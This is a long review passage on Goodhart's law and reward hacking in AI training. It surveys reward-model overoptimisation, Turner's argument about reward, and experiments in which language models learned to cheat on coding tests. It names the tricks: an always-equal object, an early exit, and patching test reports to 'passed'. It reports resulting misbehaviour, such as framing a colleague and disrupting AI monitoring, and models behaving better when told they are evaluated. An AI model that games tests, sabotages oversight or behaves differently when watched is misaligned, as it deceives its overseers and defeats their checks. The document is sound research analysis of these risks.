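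Best-of-*n* sampling applies arg max, but only to the few thousand answers that the language model generated. Even 60,000 answers amount to about 16 bits of optimisation pressure. The grader produces an explicit score, but the language model never receives it, and the procedure involves no lookahead. Proxy failure therefore doesn't require exhaustive maximisation or an agent with an internal utility function.

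The harm was also mild, since all that happened was that some answers got worse.

### Why V turned down

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because V would keep rising in Yudkowsky's bell-curve case. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from typical answers, and optimisation produces untypical ones. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length, and training will then push the language model well past the length at which longer answers stop being better. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments. A heavy-tailed error could also make V fall back, as the theorems showed, and we can't tell from the formulas alone which explanation is right.

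Larger proxies had a smaller β, and training a proxy on more comparisons generally led to a higher V and less decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. The KL penalty brought no measurable gain and had the same effect on V as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if people collected new comparisons and retrained the reward model during training. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, *k* rounds raise V by β*d* log *k*. By this formula, four rounds would let training go four times as far before V peaked, and the peak would be four times as high. They acknowledge that the gains can't continue for ever. But Turner's argument against graders concerned one that must withstand everything an agent could ever think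 of, and a grader that people keep correcting doesn't have to be that good at the start.

Reinforcement learning had to move the language model much further in KL divergence than best-of-*n* did to produce the same rise or fall, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much pressure different methods exert. A change in style that affects neither U nor V can add a lot of divergence, and a tiny, well-aimed change can have a large effect. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher V.

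The gold model limits what these results can show about people. It imitates human judges imperfectly and has the same basic design as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that a person would notice. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what judges mark as better and what they want. Both limitations probably make proxy failure look milder than it would with people as the standard.

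### Follow-ups without a reward model

These experiments used small language models from the GPT-3 family. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov et al. (2024) later looked for the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. These methods adjust the language model directly to make the answers people preferred more likely and the ones they rejected less likely. Quality still declined at higher KL divergences, often starting before training had gone through the data once.

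This result makes the explicit score less important than it seemed. These experiments don't train a grader for the language model to exploit, and Rafailov et al. say that reward hacking isn't well defined in this case. But the limited set of comparisons is still a proxy for what people want, and training can optimise for it too strongly.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also calls reward hacking a "structural instability of proxy-based alignment under scale", which is a stronger claim than the curves support. Gao and colleagues found that the decline was weaker with larger reward models, so scale improves the reward model as well as whatever is optimising against it, and the outcome depends on which improves faster.

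By 2026 the practical question had become how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from a reward model trained on *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the KL divergence. V first grows roughly as √*K*, then declines once *K* passes a critical value. Because the reward model learns from the comparisons, this critical value must depend on *M*, and developers would like to set *K* based on it.

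### Sudden drops in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated environments with nine proxies for the true reward. They made the agents more capable by giving them larger networks, finer control over their actions, less noisy observations or more training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Five of the nine proxies led to misaligned behaviour. In four cases the true reward dropped suddenly as capability increased, which would give developers less warning than a smooth curve.

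An invented traffic example shows how V can drop suddenly. Suppose a network controls a few of the cars on a motorway, and its reward is the average speed of all 100 cars. If everyone merges politely from the slip road, all 100 cars travel at 50 miles per hour. If one of the controlled cars stops and blocks the slip road, five cars stand still and the other 95 travel at 60, which raises the average to 57 even though five people never get home. A crude network may never discover how to block the road at the right moment, so making it slightly better only improves the traffic, but V collapses once a network can do it.

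In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, proxy and true reward remained correlated, so correlation did not rule out proxy failure. Sudden drops in true reward are also a problem for early stopping, which works only if someone can anticipate the drop.

By contrast, when Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, V peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, and the gap between U and V was nearly the same. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. The two findings are compatible, because finer control over a car directly widens the range of things an agent can do, while a language model that is better at imitating human answers is not necessarily better at finding a reward model's mistakes. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate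 a grader deliberately, and warned that the pattern might break when models could.

V fell in both experiments, though neither used an agent with a hand-written planner. Turner's remark about "a non-embedded argmax planner" therefore can't be a general defence against Goodhart's law. His better defence is about what training puts inside the agent.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

If a reward model overrates long answers, training will produce a language model that writes long answers. It doesn't follow that the language model is trying to get a high score. Turner made this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

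Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as a tendency to grab an object once the network recognises it as rubbish. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If the robot later learned that the button exists and could press it, doing so would strengthen a tendency to press buttons. But the robot's decisions come from tendencies to do with rubbish, and pressing the button doesn't clear any away, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it.

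Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward-optimising diner would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. The definition is about choices, so the agent needn't represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it.

Textbooks often describe a learning agent as something that maximises reward, and some theorems support this description. One method, value iteration, keeps a table of estimates of how much future reward each situation leads to, and passes these estimates back from later situations to earlier ones. If a drug gives a reward of 100 ten steps away, and each step of delay takes off 10%, the drug is worth about 35 now. That beats a reward of 1 for the rubbish at the agent's feet, so the agent goes for the drug. The theorem for value iteration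 requires the algorithm to take every situation into account. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon kill itself. He makes much the same objection to argmax planners.

#### The argument from selection

Turner rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward will produce agents that want reward. He argues that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet people do not care mainly about fitness. He adds that selection for reward is equally strong selection for anything that always comes with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

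This is convincing within its limits, but it offers little reassurance about V. An agent that chases red objects has learned the wrong thing even though every reward was correct. The same happened with Shah's quartz-seeking robot.

The argument also assumes that reward coincides with doing the task throughout training. If the agent can sometimes get reward without doing the task, training favours an agent that does whatever the grader checks over one devoted to the task. Turner's case is therefore weakest when the grader has flaws that the agent finds during training. Turner advised keeping the robot's button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do, but developers can't keep an agent away from flaws they don't know about.

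Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without teaching it to predict the consequences of its actions. He also admitted that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts with a language model, which has been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before it earns any reward. The robot in his essay is unlikely to think about its reward early on, so training has no such thoughts to strengthen. But a language model may write "the tests only check the output" on its first attempt, and if that attempt succeeds, training will strengthen whatever produced the thought.

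People are mixed evidence on whether learned agents seek reward. Turner says that we learn to care about friends and dogs and seldom seek reward for its own sake, but he guesses in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but if pleasure counted as reward, a reward optimiser, as he defines it, would make the same choice.

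### Learning to cheat on coding problems

The phrase "reward hacking" makes these questions harder to keep apart. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that, in one common sense, it is a relation between a model, its training reward and the reward its designers wanted, so nobody can diagnose it by looking at the model alone. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, likewise defines it by its effects. An agent reward hacks when it pursues a proxy that works within a familiar range of behaviour, and does worse at the true objective outside that range. Neither definition requires the agent to want reward.

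In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that language models that learned to hack the reward in Anthropic's training environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Outsiders had no access to the models or the environments, so they couldn't tell whether the result depended on something specific to Anthropic.

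A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and published the results in March 2026. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters to solve programming problems. Automatic tests decided the reward, and the team left three ways to cheat:

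- The program returns an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
- The program ends with the code for success before the tests have checked anything.
- The program adds a file that changes every test report to "passed".

In one version, the prompt described these tricks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the tricks, but the team had first trained each model on about 70,000 made-up documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described them.

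With the tricks in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. The incentive to cheat was strong because the team had chosen problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, would solve only about 5% of them. Passing the tests earned four points and laying out the reasoning correctly earned one, so even Sonnet 4.5 would average about 1.2 points per honest attempt, compared with five for cheating. The result shows that training can teach a model to do what its instructions forbid, but it provides little evidence about how often this would happen on problems that a model can solve honestly.

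When the prompt didn't describe the tricks, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. The two GPT-OSS models never did, although the documents had taught them about the tricks and cheating would have earned five points. An exhaustive maximiser would have found this reward. As Turner had argued, training can only strengthen what a model tries, and these two models apparently didn't try cheating often enough. When the team put the descriptions back into the prompt, both learned to cheat.

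#### Does the model think about its grader?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a cheating model writes that it will fool the tests, that looks like evidence of a plan to get the reward. Golechha and colleagues found that whether this evidence appeared depended on how they trained the model. Models trained without a KL penalty tended to write about the trick they then used. With a penalty, some wrote as though they were trying to solve the problem honestly and then cheated, even though the team had told the models that their reasoning must match their answers. The team compared only a few runs and does not claim to have established the cause.

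The penalty discourages unusual text, and reasoning about how to cheat is presumably unusual, so training may have removed that reasoning without removing the cheating. That would explain the mismatch without any intention to deceive.

A reader then tried one of the published models with its reasoning deleted, so it had to answer directly. It cheated in all 20 attempts. This model, at least, didn't need written reasoning to cheat, and its cheating looks more like a habit than the result of comparing plans. A model with three tricks to learn can memorise them. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a much larger variety of tricks might make it simpler to learn one general tendency to seek reward. Ruthenis had expected the same of varied training in general, but the experiment didn't test that prediction.

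### How far the effects spread

To see whether cheating made the models worse in other ways, Golechha and colleagues gave them tests unrelated to programming problems. In one, a model could frame a colleague, and in another it could disrupt a system that monitors AI. As a control, they trained the same models in the same way with the three tricks disabled. The table lists some of the runs that showed the most misalignment, so its figures are not typical.

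| Model | How it learned of the tricks | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 15% | 15% |

Some of these figures are alarming, but the pattern is uneven. The two runs of Olmo 7B that used documents differed only in their random starting conditions, yet one framed a colleague in 65% of cases and the other in 39%. On two further tests with more general questions, no run in the table gave misaligned answers more than 7.5% of the time. In a version that combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned than its control.

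The controls also weaken the simple explanation that cheating makes a model misaligned. Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even when the tricks were disabled and it could earn its reward only by honest work, so it is unclear how much of the rise in its most misaligned run was due to cheating. Reading the documents raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such effect in their model.

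The original automatic judge was itself a flawed proxy for misalignment. It sometimes marked garbled text as scheming, and it counted "I do not have goals" as a misaligned answer. Golechha and colleagues replaced it with a stricter judge, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

The open models might be too small, or the three tricks too easy to memorise. Another explanation draws on Anthropic's persona selection model, in which a language model can simulate many characters and an AI assistant's behaviour depends largely on the traits of the one it is simulating. On this view, training a model to cheat makes it more likely to simulate the sort of character who cheats, and such a character might also frame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues suspect that many open models start with a less definite character, so training has less to corrupt.

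If this is right, the same trick and the same reward could have different effects depending on what the trick means in context. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that it may misbehave, in the hope that it will behave better afterwards. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on Olmo 7B, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. The model learned to cheat with all of them, and learned fastest when the prompt asked for it. But on the two tests in the table, misalignment was highest after training with inoculating prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers call these results less clear than Anthropic's. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until some feature of the context triggers it, so apparent successes also need to be treated with caution.

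Emergent misalignment is a different danger from the one in Goodhart arguments. A model doesn't raise its score on programming tests by framing a colleague. The proxy failure happened during training, and a disposition that serves neither U nor V may have spread afterwards.

### Several motives, one training record

In December 2025 Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a "behavioral selection model" of AI motives. In this model, training favours whichever patterns in a network lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. Some people expect trained AI systems to seek reward. Others, like Turner, expect a mix of context-dependent tendencies, and some expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Redwood Research points out that the model supports all three predictions, because each kind of motive could produce behaviour that earns a high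 reward.

In a simple model, training separates an agent's tendencies only if they earn different rewards. Suppose a coding agent has three tendencies, towards writing working programs, passing tests and seeking reward, and each tendency's influence grows in proportion to the reward it earns. The tests are sound 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time they reject correct programs, and only an agent that games them gets the reward. After 500 rounds, the influence of the test-passing tendency relative to the working-program tendency will have grown by a factor of about 150. But passing tests and seeking reward always earn the same amount, so if the test-passing tendency started with nine times the influence of the reward-seeking one, that ratio will be unchanged. We can't infer the ratio from any record of the agent's rewards.

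The difference matters as soon as the situation changes.

| Situation | Agent that wants working programs | Agent that wants tests to pass | Agent that wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with sound tests | Writes a working program | Writes a working program | Writes a working program |
| Training with a faulty test | Writes a working program and loses the reward | Games the test | Games the test |
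| In use, with tests but no reward | Writes a working program | Games a test if that is easier | Has no reason to do either |
| Offered the reward while the tests still fail | Declines | Declines | Accepts |

The coding experiments covered the two training situations. They are evidence against the models having a strong desire for working programs, but they don't show which of the other two agents the models resemble, or whether the models had only a habit of ending programs early. They neither confirm nor refute Turner's thesis, because his definition of a reward optimiser is about choices like the one in the last row, which the team didn't offer its models. It is beyond reasonable doubt that reward caused the cheating, since the same training with the tricks disabled couldn't have taught it, but that doesn't show what the models were aiming at, if anything.

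Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* later widened the category of reward-seekers to include agents with other goals closely tied to what training selects. It argues that these goals, like reward-seeking, are natural guesses about what a trained agent wants, because they are simple and lead directly to rewarded behaviour. One participant in the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* thought that an agent with one of these goals would probably behave in use much as it did in training, and that its unwanted preferences would be limited in scope and time. The participant was far more worried about schemers, which can also have a perfect training record but behave well in training for the sake of some other goal.

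The behavioral selection model also leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motives, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges. Turner's argument depends heavily on reflection, since his diamond-lover is safe from its own errors only because it can foresee them. None of these training experiments followed an agent as it reflected on its own values and revised them.

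*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes that researchers could distinguish motives with the same training record by studying the network's internals, or by changing the situation so that the motives lead to different actions, as in the last two rows of the table. The second approach works only if the model doesn't treat the new situation as a test. When Golechha and colleagues added sentences to the prompts of a misaligned Olmo 32B, telling it that this was an evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. In some of the monitoring tests the model wrote that someone was evaluating it, and all of those answers counted as well behaved. The samples were small and the team isn't confident in the effect.

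## Looking inside trained networks for search and stable goals

A trained network turns an input into an action through a long series of calculations, and researchers can record every intermediate result, called an activation. They can then train a probe, a simple program that predicts some fact from the activations, such as the move a chess player will make after the next one. A successful probe proves little by itself, because the network may never use that information. A stronger method is to overwrite some of the activations and see whether the network acts differently.

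Researchers can use these methods to test Turner's picture of learned agents directly. If he is right, they should find many influences that depend on context and no single score that controls every choice.

### What would count as search

A driver who always turns left at the church has a habit. If she turns left because she can picture the roads beyond it, she is looking ahead. If she pictures two routes, estimates how long each would take and chooses the quicker, she is searching.

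Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, are stricter about search. For them a plan is just a sequence of future actions, while search means generating several whole or partial plans and selecting the one with the highest predicted value. Evidence of search in a network therefore has to show three things:

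- The network represents future states or actions.
- It represents more than one option, and something in it compares them.
- Changing these representations changes what the network does.

A Goodhart argument about planning also needs the score used in the comparison to contain errors and the search to be wide enough to reach the options that the score overrates.

### A maze network with two goals

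The best evidence for Turner's picture comes from a study he supervised. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

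The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner eventually split. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them. The researchers could predict whether it would, with 82% accuracy, from just three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. If the network were planning a route to the cheese, its choice should depend on the number of steps, not on how close the cheese was through a wall. Its attraction to the cheese seems to depend on something more like seeing cheese nearby.

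About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. When they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

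The researchers then set one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This control was partial, because the network was hard to steer towards some places. Moving the real cheese also steered the network better than editing all 11 channels that track it, so other parts of the network must track it too.

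In another experiment, Mini and colleagues measured the difference in the network's activations between mazes with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They tried a similar adjustment for the top right corner, and it worked only when added. If one number represented how much the network valued cheese, raising and lowering it should have had opposite effects, unless it was already so high that raising it further made no difference.

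These results fit Turner's account of values as separate influences that different situations activate. They provide less evidence about planning, because the researchers didn't test whether the network represents or compares routes. The results are also not reassuring about V, because the network learned to go to a corner even though the training reward was correct and could be earned only by reaching the cheese. The edited activation worked like one of Wentworth's fake diamonds, and nothing in the network rejected it, but the researchers planted it and the network did not find it by searching.

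### Strong chess without look-ahead

Chess seems to require search, so a program that plays well without it would be good evidence for learned heuristics. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million human games, used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained networks to predict these estimates. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached grandmaster level in fast games against people on the website Lichess, with a rating of 2895, but its rating against other programs was only 2299.

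This program has no explicit look-ahead, but at each turn it uses the network to score every legal move, usually about 30, and plays the arg max. Choosing the best of 30 moves is about 4.9 bits of optimisation pressure. The network's scores also reflect earlier search, because it learned from Stockfish, an engine that searches. Stockfish would have needed more than 8,800 days on a single processor to produce the training data.

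Search still helps when it is available. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The network that chooses its moves had a rating of 2292 by itself and 2858 with search. At those ratings, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without. Wei Dai's argument that competition favours agents that search more widely therefore holds in chess, where the final score can't be wrong.

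### Look-ahead inside Leela

A neural network might carry out a search internally even if the program running it has no search procedure. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for internal search in Leela's network with the outer search switched off. The network takes in a position, runs once and gives a probability for each legal move. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see which squares matter.

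They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who didn't think ahead would have little reason to pay attention to h4.

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the changed version into the original. Copying the activations for the square of the third move, h4 in this example, reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The only other squares with large effects were the one changed in the position and the one the first move goes to.

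They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. It contains 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares. When the researchers set the number for this pair to zero, the odds of the correct move fell in more than a tenth of the puzzles by at least the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

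Leela's network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, but Cruz (2025) did in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if it weighs one line against the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

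#### When caution overrules the calculation

The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked normally in these puzzles. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move.

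The last few layers seem to favour safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of these puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that the original had got wrong, but failed 129 that the original had solved. Caution presumably helps in ordinary games, but the winning move in a puzzle often looks reckless.

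Leela's network also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, this evaluator rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. The network therefore contains an explicit evaluator but doesn't maximise its ratings. Its cautious habits can override both the evaluator and the look-ahead, which is close to Turner's view that planning is one influence among many.

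In these puzzles, caution blocked a good plan. Turner's argument depends on an agent's other influences blocking bad plans that its planner overrates, which Sandmann and colleagues didn't test. They did find that the complete engine recovers the right moves given enough time to search. A developer can therefore start with a network in which habits sometimes override calculation and add a procedure that restores the calculation. The final system may behave much more like a maximiser than the network inside it.

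### Plans in a warehouse puzzle

In Sokoban, a warehouse worker has to push boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull a box, so one push against a wall can make a level impossible to complete. Researchers have studied small networks that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how boxes move. These networks run several rounds of calculation before each step.

Bush and colleagues used probes to read the network's predictions of whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it acted. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that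 worked. This suggests that the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues supported this claim with examples rather than measurements.

Their interventions were more conclusive. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk along a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. Without interference, the agent chose the short path. The researchers then added activations that meant "never" to the squares on the short path, and activations for the direction of the long path at its start. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent chose the long path in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Random changes of a similar size had this effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of them, respectively.

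In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walks in circles, and its plan changes 60% faster while it does, which suggests that it has learned to gain time for further calculation. They also looked for a representation of each plan's value but did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their strict sense.

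#### How the routes compete

A year later, a partly different team reached another conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism of the same network:

1. Certain channels represent movement in each direction. High activity at a square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction.
2. Connections between the channels extend each route, one square at a time, from the boxes and the targets.
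3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it.
4. If two routes lead from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

They tested the last step by removing the connections between two competing directions, and both routes then stayed active. They also erased the information that the route channels carry from one step to the next. Erasing it from 37 of these channels reduced the proportion of levels the network solved by 41%, compared with 10.5% for 37 channels that don't represent routes.

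Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the level of activity works like a learned estimate of value. They consider the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and say it settles whether such agents exist. Whether the network's planning counts as search depends on how strictly one reads the 2024 definition. The network generates partial plans and selects among them, but it appears to compare them square by square instead of scoring each complete plan.

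This case comes closest of these to an evaluator that a search could exploit. In training, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so a shorter route is better. Short routes usually win because they are complete sooner and can suppress their rivals, not because the activity measures their length. Finishing first is therefore a proxy for being shortest, and Taufeeque and colleagues used the difference to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

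The network did not search for this error itself, and the only harm was a longer walk. Each choice between routes also applies at most two bits of optimisation pressure, because there are at most four directions to choose from. The choices along a route of 20 squares could add up to at most 40 bits, and walls and dead ends would make the real figure much lower.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models are far larger than these networks, and researchers understand them less well. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit".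 When they inserted activations for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green".

The model therefore represented a future word, and this representation influenced the words before it. The model also had two candidates available, but the experiment did not identify how it chose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues point out in the 2025 study that explanations from this kind of experiment apply only to the prompt used, whereas the connections they found in the Sokoban network are the same for every level.

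Language models may also overrule some of their own calculations, much as Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a model's middle layers contained the correct answer but its later layers replaced it. In one study the replacement matched false examples in the prompt, and in another it agreed with the user. If people reward a model for agreeing with them, a habit of agreement is a proxy failure from training, and here it can override a correct answer the model has already computed.

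| Network | Represents the future? | Compares alternatives? | Do changes to the representation affect its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | It represents the location of a goal, but nobody tested for routes | Not tested | Yes |
| Leela's network | Yes, mainly the third move | Probably | Yes, though caution can overrule it |
| Sokoban network | Yes, up to about 50 steps ahead | Yes, between partial routes | Yes |
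| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, the rhyming word | Two candidates were present, but the comparison is unknown | Yes |

None of these studies found a network that searches for errors in its own evaluator, but none was designed to look for one. A suitable experiment would plant a known error in the evaluator of a network that plans, give the network more time to think, and measure whether it moves towards the error more often. In the 2024 Sokoban study, six extra steps of thinking raised the proportion of levels solved by 4.7%, but performance dropped slightly when the network had more than 16. Overrated plans could have caused the drop, but so could many other things, and no evidence so far connects the two.

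### Do language models have coherent preferences?

The rhyme experiment shows planning over a single line of verse, which is very different from having a goal that lasts across situations. Researchers have mostly looked for lasting goals in language models by studying the models' choices. Two papers that do this seem to contradict each other.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether a single utility function could account for the preferences a language model states across a wide range of scenarios. The fit was better for more capable models, and the paper concludes that models develop increasingly coherent value systems as they become more capable.

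Incoherence here means having circular preferences, as the tea drinker does, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options. A model with a fixed ranking that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would have them in 9% of sets, and with a 1% error rate it would have them in about 1%. So a model can become more coherent just by making fewer mistakes, without any change in its underlying ranking. More capable models may be more coherent only because they understand the options better.

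The method has other limits. A model's stated preferences may not match what it would choose when it acts. A forced choice between two options can't record a lack of preference, so the kind of gap in preferences that Thornley described could look like part of a ranking. A good fit also doesn't show how the model makes its choices. A program that always picked the option with the larger number in it would be perfectly coherent but have no values.

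*Utility Engineering* therefore shows that a utility function increasingly describes what models say, but not that models contain a "crisp" one. The result still counts slightly against Turner's view. If thousands of learned influences were each active in different contexts, we might expect a model's answers to fit any single ranking poorly, and worse as the scenarios became more varied.

#### Systematic and random errors

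*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) takes up the opposite idea. In 2023, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. The paper tests this by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to be wrong in the same way every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and a variance of 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the proportion of error that comes from variance, is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

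When a model's errors are mostly bias, its failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, but when they are mostly variance, the random part of the error, its failures look more like industrial accidents. The paper reports that the random part grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in an artificial task variance came to dominate as models got larger.

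#### Why both can be right

*Utility Engineering* measures how consistent a model's choices are overall, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measures what kind of errors remain. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as the invented figures in this table illustrate.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Large | 2 | 3 | 5 | 60% |

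The large model is more consistent than the small one, with a variance of 3 instead of 10. But its bias has fallen even further, so a larger share of its error is random.

The length of the task matters too. A model might be 99% reliable at stating which of two outcomes it prefers. But if it is also 99% reliable at each step of a 100-step task, it will complete the task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Its preferences could be perfectly stable while its attempts to act on them went wrong in unpredictable ways.

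Inconsistent behaviour can also hide a consistent goal. If one of Golechha and colleagues' cheating models had a stable goal of passing the tests, it might still use a different trick each time, so its programs would vary. Researchers would count this as variance if they measured the programs, but as bias if they measured the results.

Selecting among a model's outputs can produce Goodhart failures even when the model's errors are random. If most failures of capable models were random, that would otherwise be reassuring, because the most serious Goodhart arguments are about the consistent pursuit of a wrong target. Suppose that one answer in a hundred contains an accidental mistake that the grader greatly overrates. Somebody who asks for a single answer will rarely see this mistake, but somebody who generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will have at least one such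 answer among them 99.3% of the time, and will probably keep it. Selection therefore turns the model's random errors into systematic errors of the whole process. In this case more variance makes the problem worse, because the selection is made from a wider range of mistakes.

### No planner and no utility function?

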